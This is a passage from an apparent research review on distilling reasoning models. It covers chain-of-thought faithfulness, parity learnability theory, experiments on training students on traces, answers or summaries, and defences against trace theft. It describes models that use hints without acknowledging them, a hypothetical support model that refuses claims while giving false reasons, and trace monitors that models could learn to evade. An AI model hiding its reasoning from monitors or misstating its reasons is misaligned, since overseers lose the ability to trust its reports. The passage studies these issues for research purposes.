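The evaluation group METR tested the idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from trivial to complex. One was a fake note from a programmer that gave the answer as the length of a line of placeholder text plus 4,002. The group also asked each model to solve the clues without reasoning. METR classed a clue as requiring a trace if the model assigned the right answer a probability of 1% or less.

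In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is relaxed enough that, for the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a trace would pass if it described a dream about multiplying 8 by 2 and then added 7, because it shows the arithmetic despite giving a false source. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more often.

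Dhoot and Hao found much the same in newer models. One of their harder hints gives the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the answer is C. Such hints increased how often models followed a hint without acknowledging it, but by at most 5 percentage points. The increase was small partly because models seldom followed the harder hints. When they did, they generally wrote out the calculation.

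Whether a task requires written steps depends on the model. Most of the models that Dhoot and Hao tested needed a trace to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As teachers improve, they may do more of their work without writing it in the trace. So far, however, models often write out steps that they could skip. For every combination of model and type of hint, more than 70% of the traces that followed a hint mentioned it, even where the model could have worked out the hint without a trace. Dhoot and Hao warn that models could stop doing this if developers trained them against the monitors that read their traces.

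### Quick judgements and written rules

If traces are most reliable where a model needs them, the faithfulness objection should be strongest for quick judgements, such as whether a request breaks a rule, and weakest for long calculations. The results from METR and Boppana and colleagues support this for arithmetic and science questions, but a literature search found no study that measures whether a model's stated reasons are faithful when the model itself applies a written rule.

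Some studies come close to testing this. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares the rules that models cite when they apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The models cited only a small part of the policy, and when two models disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different rules. The comparison doesn't establish whether the cited rule determined the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of denied requests, but a separate rule system makes those decisions and the language model only explains them. It does show that a true explanation can be useless, because if two rules each forbid a request, an applicant who fixes only the problem the explanation names will still be refused.

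Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested quick judgements made without a written rule. Small open models chose between items such as films and named a fact that was missing from one they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact. One group of three models chose the rejected item more often with this sentence than with an irrelevant one of similar length. Three other models showed no reliable difference, and neither did the first group when it had more items to choose from. The stated reasons may have affected the models' choices, but probably not much.

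By contrast, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that whether a reasoning model refuses a request depends partly on what it has written in its trace.

Applying a rule can involve some steps that a model can do without writing them out and others that it may need to write out. A model can tell that $140 is less than $180 without written steps. To apply the exception, it has to read the dates in the account record and count the refunds from the past 90 days, and a small teacher may need to do that in writing. If so, its traces would be most faithful about the exception, which is the part of the rule that is hardest to infer from its answers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

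### What an unfaithful trace does to a student

These tests show that a trace can be wrong about why the teacher gave an answer. But none of them involves training a student, so they don't show whether a student does better with the trace or without it, which a developer needs to know.

Suppose the support model wrongly refuses 30 of 1,000 valid claims because the customers were rude, and gives a plausible but false reason each time. Deleting the traces removes the false reasons but leaves the refusals, so a student trained on the answers can still learn to refuse rude customers. A student trained on the traces might also learn to give false reasons for its refusals, which would make the bias harder to notice. But the other 970 traces may contain the correct rule and help the student apply it. To find out which effect is larger, a developer could train one student with the traces and one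 without, then test both on polite and rude versions of the same claims.

The multiplication example shows why even a thoroughly unfaithful trace might help the student. The student learns from the written steps, which work whether or not the teacher used them. Experiments that train students on incoherent or invented rationales test this more directly.

Traces can also help a developer who never trains on them. METR had OpenAI's o3 read traces and decide whether a model had solved a problem itself or used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did almost as well on trivial clues, which the traces often didn't mention. A developer could use a similar detector to remove suspect examples and then train the student on the remaining answers, although the effect of rudeness on a refund decision may be harder to detect than the use of a clue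 in a mathematics problem.

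## What is lost when the student sees only answers?

A student that sees only answers mainly loses guidance on how to find the rule behind them. A reasoning trace often reveals more about the rule than the answer does. Many answers together can determine the rule, but some rules are so hard to work out from answers that ordinary training fails even when only one rule fits the data.

### The information argument

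Singh and colleagues argue that output-only supervision loses information. In their chain from question X through reasoning R to answer Y, different traces can lead to the same answer. Someone who knows only X and Y therefore remains uncertain about R:

H(R | X, Y) > 0

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit.

This inequality is nearly always true, but it doesn't show that the student misses anything useful. Suppose the support model is equally likely to begin its trace with "The boots cost $140" or "Price of boots: $140". That adds one bit of uncertainty about the trace, and the missing bit has nothing to do with refunds. The student misses something useful only if the trace contains information about the rule, f*, that the question and answer don't:

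I(R; f* | X, Y) > 0

*I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Singh and colleagues present the entropy inequality as a more direct version of the mutual-information inequality, but the entropy inequality is weaker and doesn't imply the other.

The refused boots do meet the stricter condition. The trace shows that the account history decided the case, and the answer doesn't. But a student sees thousands of answers, and after n examples the traces can add no more than the uncertainty about the rule that the n answers leave:

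I(R₁…Rₙ; f* | X₁…Xₙ, Y₁…Yₙ) ≤ H(f* | X₁…Xₙ, Y₁…Yₙ)

A refund limit of up to $1,000, set to the cent, has 100,000 possible values, or 16.6 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. One trace that includes the limit removes all of that uncertainty. Seventeen well-chosen answers do the same, after which traces provide no more information about the limit. Traces help the student for longer in learning the exception for frequent refunds, because few requests trigger it.

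Singh and colleagues also propose that a student's parameters can hold no more information about the rule than the teacher's answers carry. They call this inequality "conceptual" and allow for the effects of optimisation and finite samples. A version that counts all n answers is a standard result for a student that starts out knowing nothing about the rule. The bound is loose, however, since a thousand yes-or-no decisions can carry up to 1,000 bits and specifying the refund limit takes 17.

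They conclude from this argument that a student trained without traces will tend to rely on shortcuts, which work on typical questions and fail on longer or unusual ones. That may well happen, but lost information alone isn't enough to explain it. The result also depends on which rule training finds among those that fit the answers, and on how hard the right one is to find.

### A rule that is easy to identify and hard to find

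Suppose each question is a string of 100 random bits, and the answer is whether a secret set of ten positions contains an odd number of ones. Computer scientists call this a parity problem. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten positions from 100.

Each answer rules out about half of the remaining sets, so about 44 answers are enough in principle, because 2⁴⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹³. With 54 random questions, the chance that even one wrong set fits every answer is about one in 1,000. A computer checking a million sets per second would need up to 200 days to find the right one.

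Training a language model involves measuring how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then moving all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it, rather than checking candidate rules one at a time. This works well when a nearly correct rule gives nearly correct answers. If the refund limit is $180 and claims are spread evenly up to $1,000, a student that uses $300 is wrong on 12% of claims, and one that uses $170 is wrong on 1%, so training can move the student's limit gradually towards $180.

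Parity offers no such path, because no single bit is correlated with the answer. Even a set with nine correct positions and one wrong one predicts the answer exactly half the time. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain that the training signal distinguishing one secret set from another is therefore exponentially small, so slight errors in the calculation obscure it.

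Now suppose the teacher writes a trace that goes through the secret positions in a fixed order and records the running parity after each one. In a small example from *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the string is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the secret positions are the first, second and fourth. The running parity is 0, then 1, then 0, and the last value is the answer.

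In the 100-bit problem, the first entry in the trace copies one input bit, so the student only has to find which of 100 positions always matches it. Each later entry combines the previous entry with one more input bit, so the student again has at most 100 candidates. The student can learn each step separately, and getting one right immediately improves its predictions.

Twenty such traces would identify all ten positions, again with about a one in 1,000 chance of error. The traces reduce the number of examples needed from 54 to 20, but they help mainly by making the search easier, because they reduce the number of candidates from 17 trillion to fewer than 1,000.

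Someone who knows that the rule is a parity can work it out from the answers alone. Each labelled string is an equation with 100 unknowns, and Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations, solves such systems efficiently. For 100 bits it needs little more than 100 examples and roughly a million operations, so the difficulty comes from the way the student learns.

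### What supervised steps make learnable

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that a neural network can learn such a problem with supervised steps but not without them. In its version, the secret set contains half of the input bits, and the steps give the parity of pairs of secret bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. With these steps, the number of training updates a simple network needs grows polynomially with the input length, instead of exponentially as it does without them.

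They also tried the problem on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It was the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model. With 32 input bits there are about 600 million possible secret sets, and about 30 answers could narrow them down almost to one. The transformer learned the task easily when trained with the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training updates.

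Wen and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can represent parity without writing any steps, so the network wasn't too small to hold the rule. But training it on answers alone with limited memory takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the size of the secret set. When the training data include the running parity, that number grows almost in proportion to the length of the input. Kim and Suzuki proved that one training update can be enough for their own simplified transformer, as long as the training data supply the correct earlier steps.

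The proofs that training fails without steps apply to particular training methods. Wies and colleagues note that theirs covers gradient descent on the full data. Other researchers have shown that gradient descent on random samples can learn parities efficiently if the network starts from specially constructed parameters. Neural networks can therefore learn parity in principle, though nobody trains commercial models this way.

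Some other rules are even harder to learn because they have no shortcut like Gaussian elimination. Good encryption, for example, produces output that looks random to anyone without the key, so a student that learned to predict it from examples would have broken the code. Wies and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some rules are quick to compute but that no efficient method can learn them from answers alone. A neural network can learn those rules if the training data include every intermediate result.

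Real traces seldom include every intermediate result, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few steps would help as much. Their proof also assumes that the supplied steps are correct. In use, the student builds on its own steps, so errors add up. If each of ten steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1% of the time. With 1,000 steps, this upper limit reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

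### How many examples a trace is worth

Traces can also reduce the number of examples the student needs, though by how much depends on the rule. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models a teacher that repeatedly applies one fixed procedure, adding a token each time, until the last token is the answer. If the student has to choose from a finite list of procedures, the same number of examples is guaranteed to be enough with or without traces, and that number grows with the logarithm of the list's length. This is why a few dozen answers are enough for 17 trillion secret sets.

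For infinite families of procedures, Joshi and colleagues use the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers a family can produce. The number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps when the student sees only answers, but they showed that it grows at most logarithmically with traces. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then proved that for any family with a finite VC dimension, the number of traces needed doesn't depend on their length. Depending on the family, the number of examples needed with answers alone can grow at almost any rate from none to proportional, so a student without traces could need many more examples or hardly any more.

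Joshi and colleagues consider the saving in computation perhaps the biggest advantage of traces. One of their examples is a procedure that writes a 1 when a weighted sum of the most recent bits reaches a cut-off, and a 0 otherwise. With the full trace, every bit gives the student one inequality on the weights, and standard software can solve thousands of these quickly. Without the trace, the student doesn't know the bits that went into the later sums. Joshi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can then learn the procedure in general, under an assumption that follows from, for example, the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption.

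These theoretical models assume a deterministic teacher, but language models usually sample their tokens. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) extends the theory to teachers that sample. It proves that a student can learn a trace of M steps by learning to predict single steps M times more accurately, with error measured by the same divergence as in ordinary distillation.

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures how much a trace helps to tell two rules apart. The measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that both rules would produce the same trace and the same answer to a random question. The larger it is, the fewer examples the student needs.

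Suppose a student has to learn whether the refund limit is $180 or $190. If claims are spread evenly up to $1,000, the two limits give different answers on only 1% of them, so the student needs about 300 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing one that distinguishes them. If each trace includes the limit, one example is enough. If the traces only record that the model checked the price, they are the same under both limits and give the student no more information than the answers do.

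In simulations, Altabaa and colleagues found gains between these extremes. One task was to learn a simple machine that reads ten symbols and moves from state to state. Their measure predicted that a trace listing those states would be worth about 600 answers, which is consistent with the measured gain of between 100 and 1,000 times. For a procedure much like the one with the weighted sums, the predicted gain was sixfold and the measured gain about fivefold. These figures show how much the value of a trace can vary, but both tasks are tiny, so the figures can't predict its value for a language model.

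### Answering in one pass

A student that answers immediately also does less computation before it answers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another, so a student with 32 layers performs 32 steps in sequence before it produces the first token of its answer. A teacher of the same size that first writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 32,000, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass.

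Kim and Suzuki cite a proof by Feng and colleagues that a transformer of fixed size can solve some arithmetic tasks by writing out steps, but can't solve them directly. More training data wouldn't remove that limit. The student would need to have more layers, use an external tool such as a calculator, or write out its own steps.

How much this matters depends on the task and the student. A fairly small student might manage the shop's refund rule in one pass, but it probably couldn't manage a long proof or a complicated schedule that way.

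### Full probabilities and single answers

Part of the loss comes from training on sampled answers, and a developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can avoid that part. If the teacher approves a borderline refund 90% of the time, the developer would need about 100 samples to estimate that rate to within roughly three percentage points. If the teacher decides without first writing a reasoning trace, its probabilities give the exact rate at once.

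Probabilities can also show how close a case is to the limit. If the teacher approves a $100 claim with probability 0.99 and a $175 claim with probability 0.8, the student can learn that the second is nearer the limit, though a sampled answer would probably be "approved" for both. If the teacher always gets parity right, however, its probabilities are 0 and 1, so they give the student no more information than the answer does.

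### When long traces make a small student worse

In theory, traces never reduce the information available to a student that can reproduce them. But Altabaa and colleagues show that traces can do harm when a student could learn the answers but not the traces. Training then rewards the student for imitating text it can't reproduce correctly, which may not improve its answers.

Small language models may have this problem. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One set came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model that writes long traces in which it reconsiders its steps. The other came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size that writes short worked solutions. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

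| Student | Trained on long traces | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The number in each student's name is its size in billions of parameters. Long traces gave worse results up to 3 billion parameters and better results from 7 billion. The Llama students switched at a similar point, between 3 and 8 billion. Some of the gaps are small and may be partly due to chance. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, two problems from the AIME competition account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gap. But the steady change across six sizes is hard to attribute to chance.

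The smallest students also did better with a small teacher than with a large one. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 20.4 after training on solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9 with a 72-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the mathematical knowledge to follow advanced reasoning. Their finding that long traces did less harm to a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics than to a general model of the same size supports this explanation. They also found that training mainly affected the students' use of stylistic words such as "wait" and "But", so a small student may learn a reasoning model's style more easily than its way of solving problems.

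The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9 when trained on a mix of one long trace for every four short solutions, higher than when trained on either kind alone.

The experiment suggests that an outsider who can't see a teacher's trace may lose little by training a small student on the teacher's replies, as long as they contain worked solutions. It doesn't show that a small student would do better with bare answers, because even the short solutions go through the problem step by step.

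## How much ability does a student lose when trained on answers alone?

A student trained on answers alone loses a lot of ability in mathematics but much less on questions that mainly test knowledge. Some students do worse after training on a strong teacher's answers than before. The loss also depends on what the answers look like, whether the student can still write its own reasoning, and what training follows.

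### Ten thousand questions for DeepSeek-R1

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) compared several kinds of training data from DeepSeek-R1, a teacher that shows its reasoning traces. They gave it 10,000 questions on mathematics, science, programming and logic, then trained two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on different parts of its output, going through the data three times.

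The researchers tested the students on MATH500 (competition-level mathematics), JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
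| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Traces and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

After training on answers, Qwen solved about 51 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH500 than before. The standard error of that difference is roughly 15 problems, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. After training on traces, Qwen solved only five more problems than before, which could easily be chance. On JEEBench, however, training on traces raised Qwen's score by 15.4 points, while training on answers lowered it by 6.7. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 87.1% on JEEBench, so training on traces closed about a quarter of the gap between student and teacher.

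Training on answers alone barely changed Llama's scores on MATH500 and JEEBench, while training on reasoning traces raised them by 17.5 and 7.2 points. Both kinds of training lowered its programming scores. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was too mathematical in style for programming problems and that its format didn't suit the test.

### Why answers can make a student worse

Qwen started with an unusually high score on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues think its developers had already optimised it for that kind of test, so further training could easily disturb what it had learned. This may explain the drop on MATH500, but Qwen also got worse on the other two tests.

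The form of the answers may also matter. A reasoning model usually tries out ideas and checks them in its trace, then writes a short solution for the user. A student trained on that solution learns to write it without first trying out and checking ideas. Suppose Qwen used to solve a problem in twenty cautious lines and now imitates a teacher that uses six. If one of those six lines contains a step that Qwen can't do in one go, it will get the problem wrong, even though its old method would have worked. The comparison doesn't test this explanation directly.

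The loss can vary widely with the teacher. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same students on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Llama's MATH500 score fell from 42.1% to 13.0%, while Qwen's fell only to 68.4%. The two teachers have nearly equal MATH500 scores (91.4% for GPT-5.4 mini and 91.6% for DeepSeek-R1), so a difference in ability can't explain why one set of answers harmed Llama so much more than the other.

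### Mathematics suffers most

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) used far more data and tested more subjects. Its main teacher, Qwen3.5-397B, produced about 283,000 traces that led to correct answers. A grid of 48 training runs, with two teachers and four students, compared training on full traces, on traces shortened by another model, and on answers alone. Extra runs used full traces cut off at the length of their shortened versions, typically about a tenth of the original length.

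The table shows results, as percentages, for one student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. It was trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Test | Full trace | Shortened trace | Trace cut off at the same length | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.3 | 88.9 | 61.2 | 31.9 |
| Science | 94.5 | 93.2 | 93.8 | 91.1 |
| Medicine | 75.5 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 65.3 |
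| Common sense | 84.8 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 79.8 |
| Reasoning, on tests unlike the training data | 92.2 | 87.0 | 82.8 | 76.5 |
| Knowledge, on subjects outside the training data | 85.4 | 81.6 | 83.0 | 79.9 |

Without traces, the student lost 62 points in mathematics but only 3 in science, as expected from the theory of learning from steps. Most of the mathematics questions require the student to calculate a number, and a student that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation in one pass. The science questions are multiple-choice, and a student can often pick the right option from memory.

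The results for cut-off traces, which stop after the first tenth, also support this explanation. In science, students trained on them did as well as students trained on shortened traces of the same length, but in mathematics they scored 28 points lower. A shortened trace still leads to the answer, while a cut-off trace omits most of the calculation.

Full traces require much more computation, both in training and in use. Training Llama-3.1-8B on them took 2.7 hours, about 22 times as long as training it on answers alone. After LoRA training on full traces, the student wrote about 3,500 tokens per question, compared with two after training on answers. Its overall accuracy was 65.7% with traces and 59.0% without. A firm that needs millions of quick classifications might accept a loss of about seven points to save that computation, but in mathematics the student's accuracy fell from 45.8% to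 13.1%.

Llama's mathematics score with full traces was low partly because its reasoning ran past the limit of 8,192 tokens on 15.4% of all questions. Training on the shortened traces in the table raised that score to 54.6%, and training on full traces from gpt-oss-120B, a teacher that writes about half as much, raised it to 69.0%. Li and colleagues found that long traces can harm small students, and some of that harm may therefore come from students reaching the token limit before they answer.

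The answer-only runs became erratic when Griot and colleagues updated all of a student's parameters instead of using LoRA. Qwen3.5-9B fell to 55.0% overall and Qwen3.5-0.8B to 0.1%, and both kept writing until they reached the token limit on nearly every question. These students had not learned when to stop, so their scores are weak evidence of what information the answers lacked. Griot and colleagues suggest that such models may need a different training set-up to learn to answer directly.

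A developer wouldn't necessarily notice such failures during training. Qwen3.5-9B could end with a lower training loss when trained on answers alone than on full traces (0.289 against 0.314), even though it was much less accurate afterwards. A short answer can be easier to predict than a long argument. The developer has to test the student on new questions to find out what it can do.

### Summaries can do more harm than bare answers

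Outsiders often get a summary of the teacher's reasoning along with its answer. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, adding summaries written by another model raised every score by 0.2 to 2.4 points over training on answers alone. The summaries that GPT-5.4 mini's own service returned affected Qwen very differently.

| Training data | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
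|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| Its summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Reconstructed traces and its answers | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |

After training with summaries, Qwen's score on JEEBench fell to 1.6%, and its programming score fell from 28.9% to zero. The student had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the tests could grade, rather than forgotten nearly all its physics and chemistry.

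The style of the summaries may have contributed. In one example, the task is to find a number that makes two vectors parallel. The summary lists the planned steps, which are to compute the first vector, then the second, and then set up a proportion, but it includes none of the results. A student that imitates it would learn to describe a calculation without doing it.

The last row of the table shows how the students did when trained on traces that a different model wrote to fit GPT-5.4 mini's questions, summaries and answers. These traces needn't resemble the hidden originals, but both students did much better with them than with the summaries. Much of that improvement may come from DeepSeek-R1, which was used in the reconstruction. When trained on DeepSeek-R1's own traces instead, Qwen did equally well on JEEBench and Llama did better on both tests.

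Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a much weaker model in place of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on the reconstructed traces and 19.7% after training on the weaker model's own traces. At least part of that gain seems to come from GPT-5.4 mini's output. A provider that hides its traces may therefore still reveal enough to improve a competitor's student, even if the student would learn little from training directly on the visible text.

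### What reinforcement learning changes

Most of these comparisons test the student right after it finishes imitating the teacher. Commercial developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries to solve problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of distillation should include this stage.

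They first compared reinforcement learning and distillation on the same mathematics questions. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone produced a better student than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced the best one. Reinforcement learning in mathematics needs only a way to check the final answer, not worked solutions. A set of bare answers may therefore still be useful as an answer key, even if it is poor material for imitation.

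Distillation helps because reinforcement learning can only reinforce a correct attempt if the student makes one. Suppose the student tries each problem eight times and has a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%

so the student will nearly always fail all eight times and learn nothing from the problem. If distillation raises the chance per attempt to 5%, the figure becomes

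1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

and training has something to work with. A student that solves 5% of such problems would still look poor in a test straight after distillation. But its traces have already done most of what reinforcement learning requires, and rough or partly wrong traces might do the same.

The experiments fit this account. Javaheri and colleagues measured how often a student solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Distillation improved this rate more than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy more.

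They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on output from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version learned from the teacher's full traces and another from traces that a weak model had rebuilt from summaries. The second was less accurate after distillation, but after reinforcement learning the two scored essentially the same on MATH500 and Minerva, two of the harder mathematics tests. Both did better than a student that skipped distillation.

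The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. For Gemini Flash 3.6, the researchers had no full traces to compare with. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, students trained on rebuilt traces sometimes lost more ability than students trained on full ones.

Reinforcement learning also offset some of the effects of deliberately damaging the traces. Antidistillation sampling alters a teacher's output so that students learn less from it. At settings that lowered the teacher's own performance by 10% or 30%, a small student did worse after distillation on the altered traces, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap. Only the strongest setting, which lowered the teacher's performance by 86%, had a lasting effect, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the teacher being very bad.

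These experiments show that, in mathematics, a student doesn't need the teacher's exact trace if it gets some written reasoning. But none of them includes a student trained on bare answers and then given reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear how far reinforcement learning could repair the damage that training on answers alone did to Qwen.

### OpenAI's result for cybersecurity

In November 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment in which exact traces kept their advantage over summaries after reinforcement learning. An "Astra-class" teacher carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student on the summaries that users see and another on the full traces, then gave both light reinforcement learning. The scores appear in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

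Two cybersecurity tests followed. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The first four rows below give the students' scores at the highest token limit, about 520,000.

| Test and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
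| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, after, with about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved both students. The difference between them narrowed from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but widened from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench, so these results don't suggest that the gap was about to disappear.

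With a small token limit, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, probably because it had learned to reason more briefly and so finished within the limit more often. Griot and colleagues also found that students trained on short traces wrote short traces. Either summaries or traces can therefore come out ahead in a comparison, depending on how long the tester lets the students think.

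OpenAI's result seems to contradict Javaheri and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

- OpenAI's student learned from the summaries themselves. The students in the Oxford-led study learned from full-length traces rebuilt from summaries, and Zhang and colleagues found that this can make an enormous difference.
- The mathematics problems have one short answer that a program can check. An attack on a piece of software can take many steps, and a summary may omit a detail on which a later step depends.
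- O’Shei describes OpenAI's summaries as high-level. In the experiment with the Qwen teacher, each summary included the key results of the steps.
- OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning. More of it might have narrowed the gap, though the ExploitBench scores give no particular reason to expect so.
- Javaheri and colleagues could only afford reinforcement learning for students of up to 3 billion parameters. The news report doesn't give the size of OpenAI's student.

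The difference between summaries and rebuilt traces is probably the most important one. OpenAI showed that exact traces are better than summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues showed that exact traces are no better than good rebuilt ones. Both results could hold for the same task. Training a third student on rebuilt traces and giving it OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would settle much of the question. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its hidden traces are worth protecting, which is a reason to repeat the experiment elsewhere.

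### Judging only what an agent does

An agent is a model that works through a task in many turns, for example by searching documents, running a program and reading the result. Its commands are visible even when its reasoning is hidden. *Muted Distillation* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student agent can learn from a teacher that judges only these visible parts.

Their starting point is on-policy distillation, which reverses the usual roles. The student attempts the task, and the teacher reads the attempt and calculates how probable it would have found each token. Training then makes the student prefer tokens that the teacher finds likely. The loss is the reverse of the ordinary divergence, with the student's probabilities as the weights:

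KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σ_y p_S(y|x) · log [ p_S(y|x) / p_T(y|x) ]

In the earlier example of a teacher that outputs "approved" 90% of the time, the ordinary loss is lower for a student that does so 60% of the time than for one that does so 99.9% of the time. The reverse loss is higher for the first student, at about 0.31, than for the second, at about 0.10. It rises sharply when a student produces outputs that the teacher would rarely produce, and much less when the student leaves out some of the teacher's possible outputs.

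In the standard method, the teacher reads and scores the student's reasoning as well as its commands. In the "muted" version, the teacher sees an empty block in place of the reasoning and scores only the visible text that follows. The student still reasons before it acts, but it gets no direct feedback on that reasoning.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with a teacher about 100 times its size. OfficeQA Pro tests question answering over a large archive of US Treasury documents, and SpreadsheetBench tests spreadsheet editing. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded and how many tokens, in thousands, the model wrote per task.

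| Training | OfficeQA Pro, success | OfficeQA Pro, tokens | SpreadsheetBench, success | SpreadsheetBench, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 24.4 | 30.9% | 14.8 |
| Imitation of the teacher's own attempts | 30.1% | 30.7 | 49.8% | 24.8 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 35.0% | 36.0 | 55.5% | 19.5 |
| Scoring only the visible text | 32.0% | 26.8 | 55.5% | 18.3 |
| Scoring only the visible text, reasoning hidden | 37.7% | 15.6 | 60.3% | 9.1 |
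| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 42.4% | 13.3 | 57.7% | 35.3 |

Scoring only the visible text lowered the student's accuracy by 3 points on OfficeQA Pro and left it unchanged on SpreadsheetBench. The student improved only when the researchers also hid its reasoning from the teacher.

They traced this to how the student's reasoning affected the teacher. When the teacher continued a half-finished piece of it, it was about twice as likely to write words such as "wait" and "hmm", and it tended to prolong the argument. The student learned to do the same. The teacher was also more likely to accept a command after reading the reasons for it. Hiding the reasoning raised the divergence over the first eight visible tokens from about 0.10 to 0.35, so the student got a much stronger correction.

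The muted student received none of the teacher's reasoning, since the teacher judged each command without writing a trace. It still nearly tripled its success rate on OfficeQA Pro and beat the student that imitated the teacher's own attempts. Other differences between the two methods may explain part of that result, because the muted student was corrected on its own mistakes while the other student copied the teacher's work. Still, the result shows that a student can gain a lot from a teacher without its traces if the student can already reason and can keep doing so.

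This method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which a developer can get from its own teacher but an outsider usually can't. For instance, the shop could let a student reason through each refund in its own words and have the support model score only the reply to the customer.

### When the student stops reasoning

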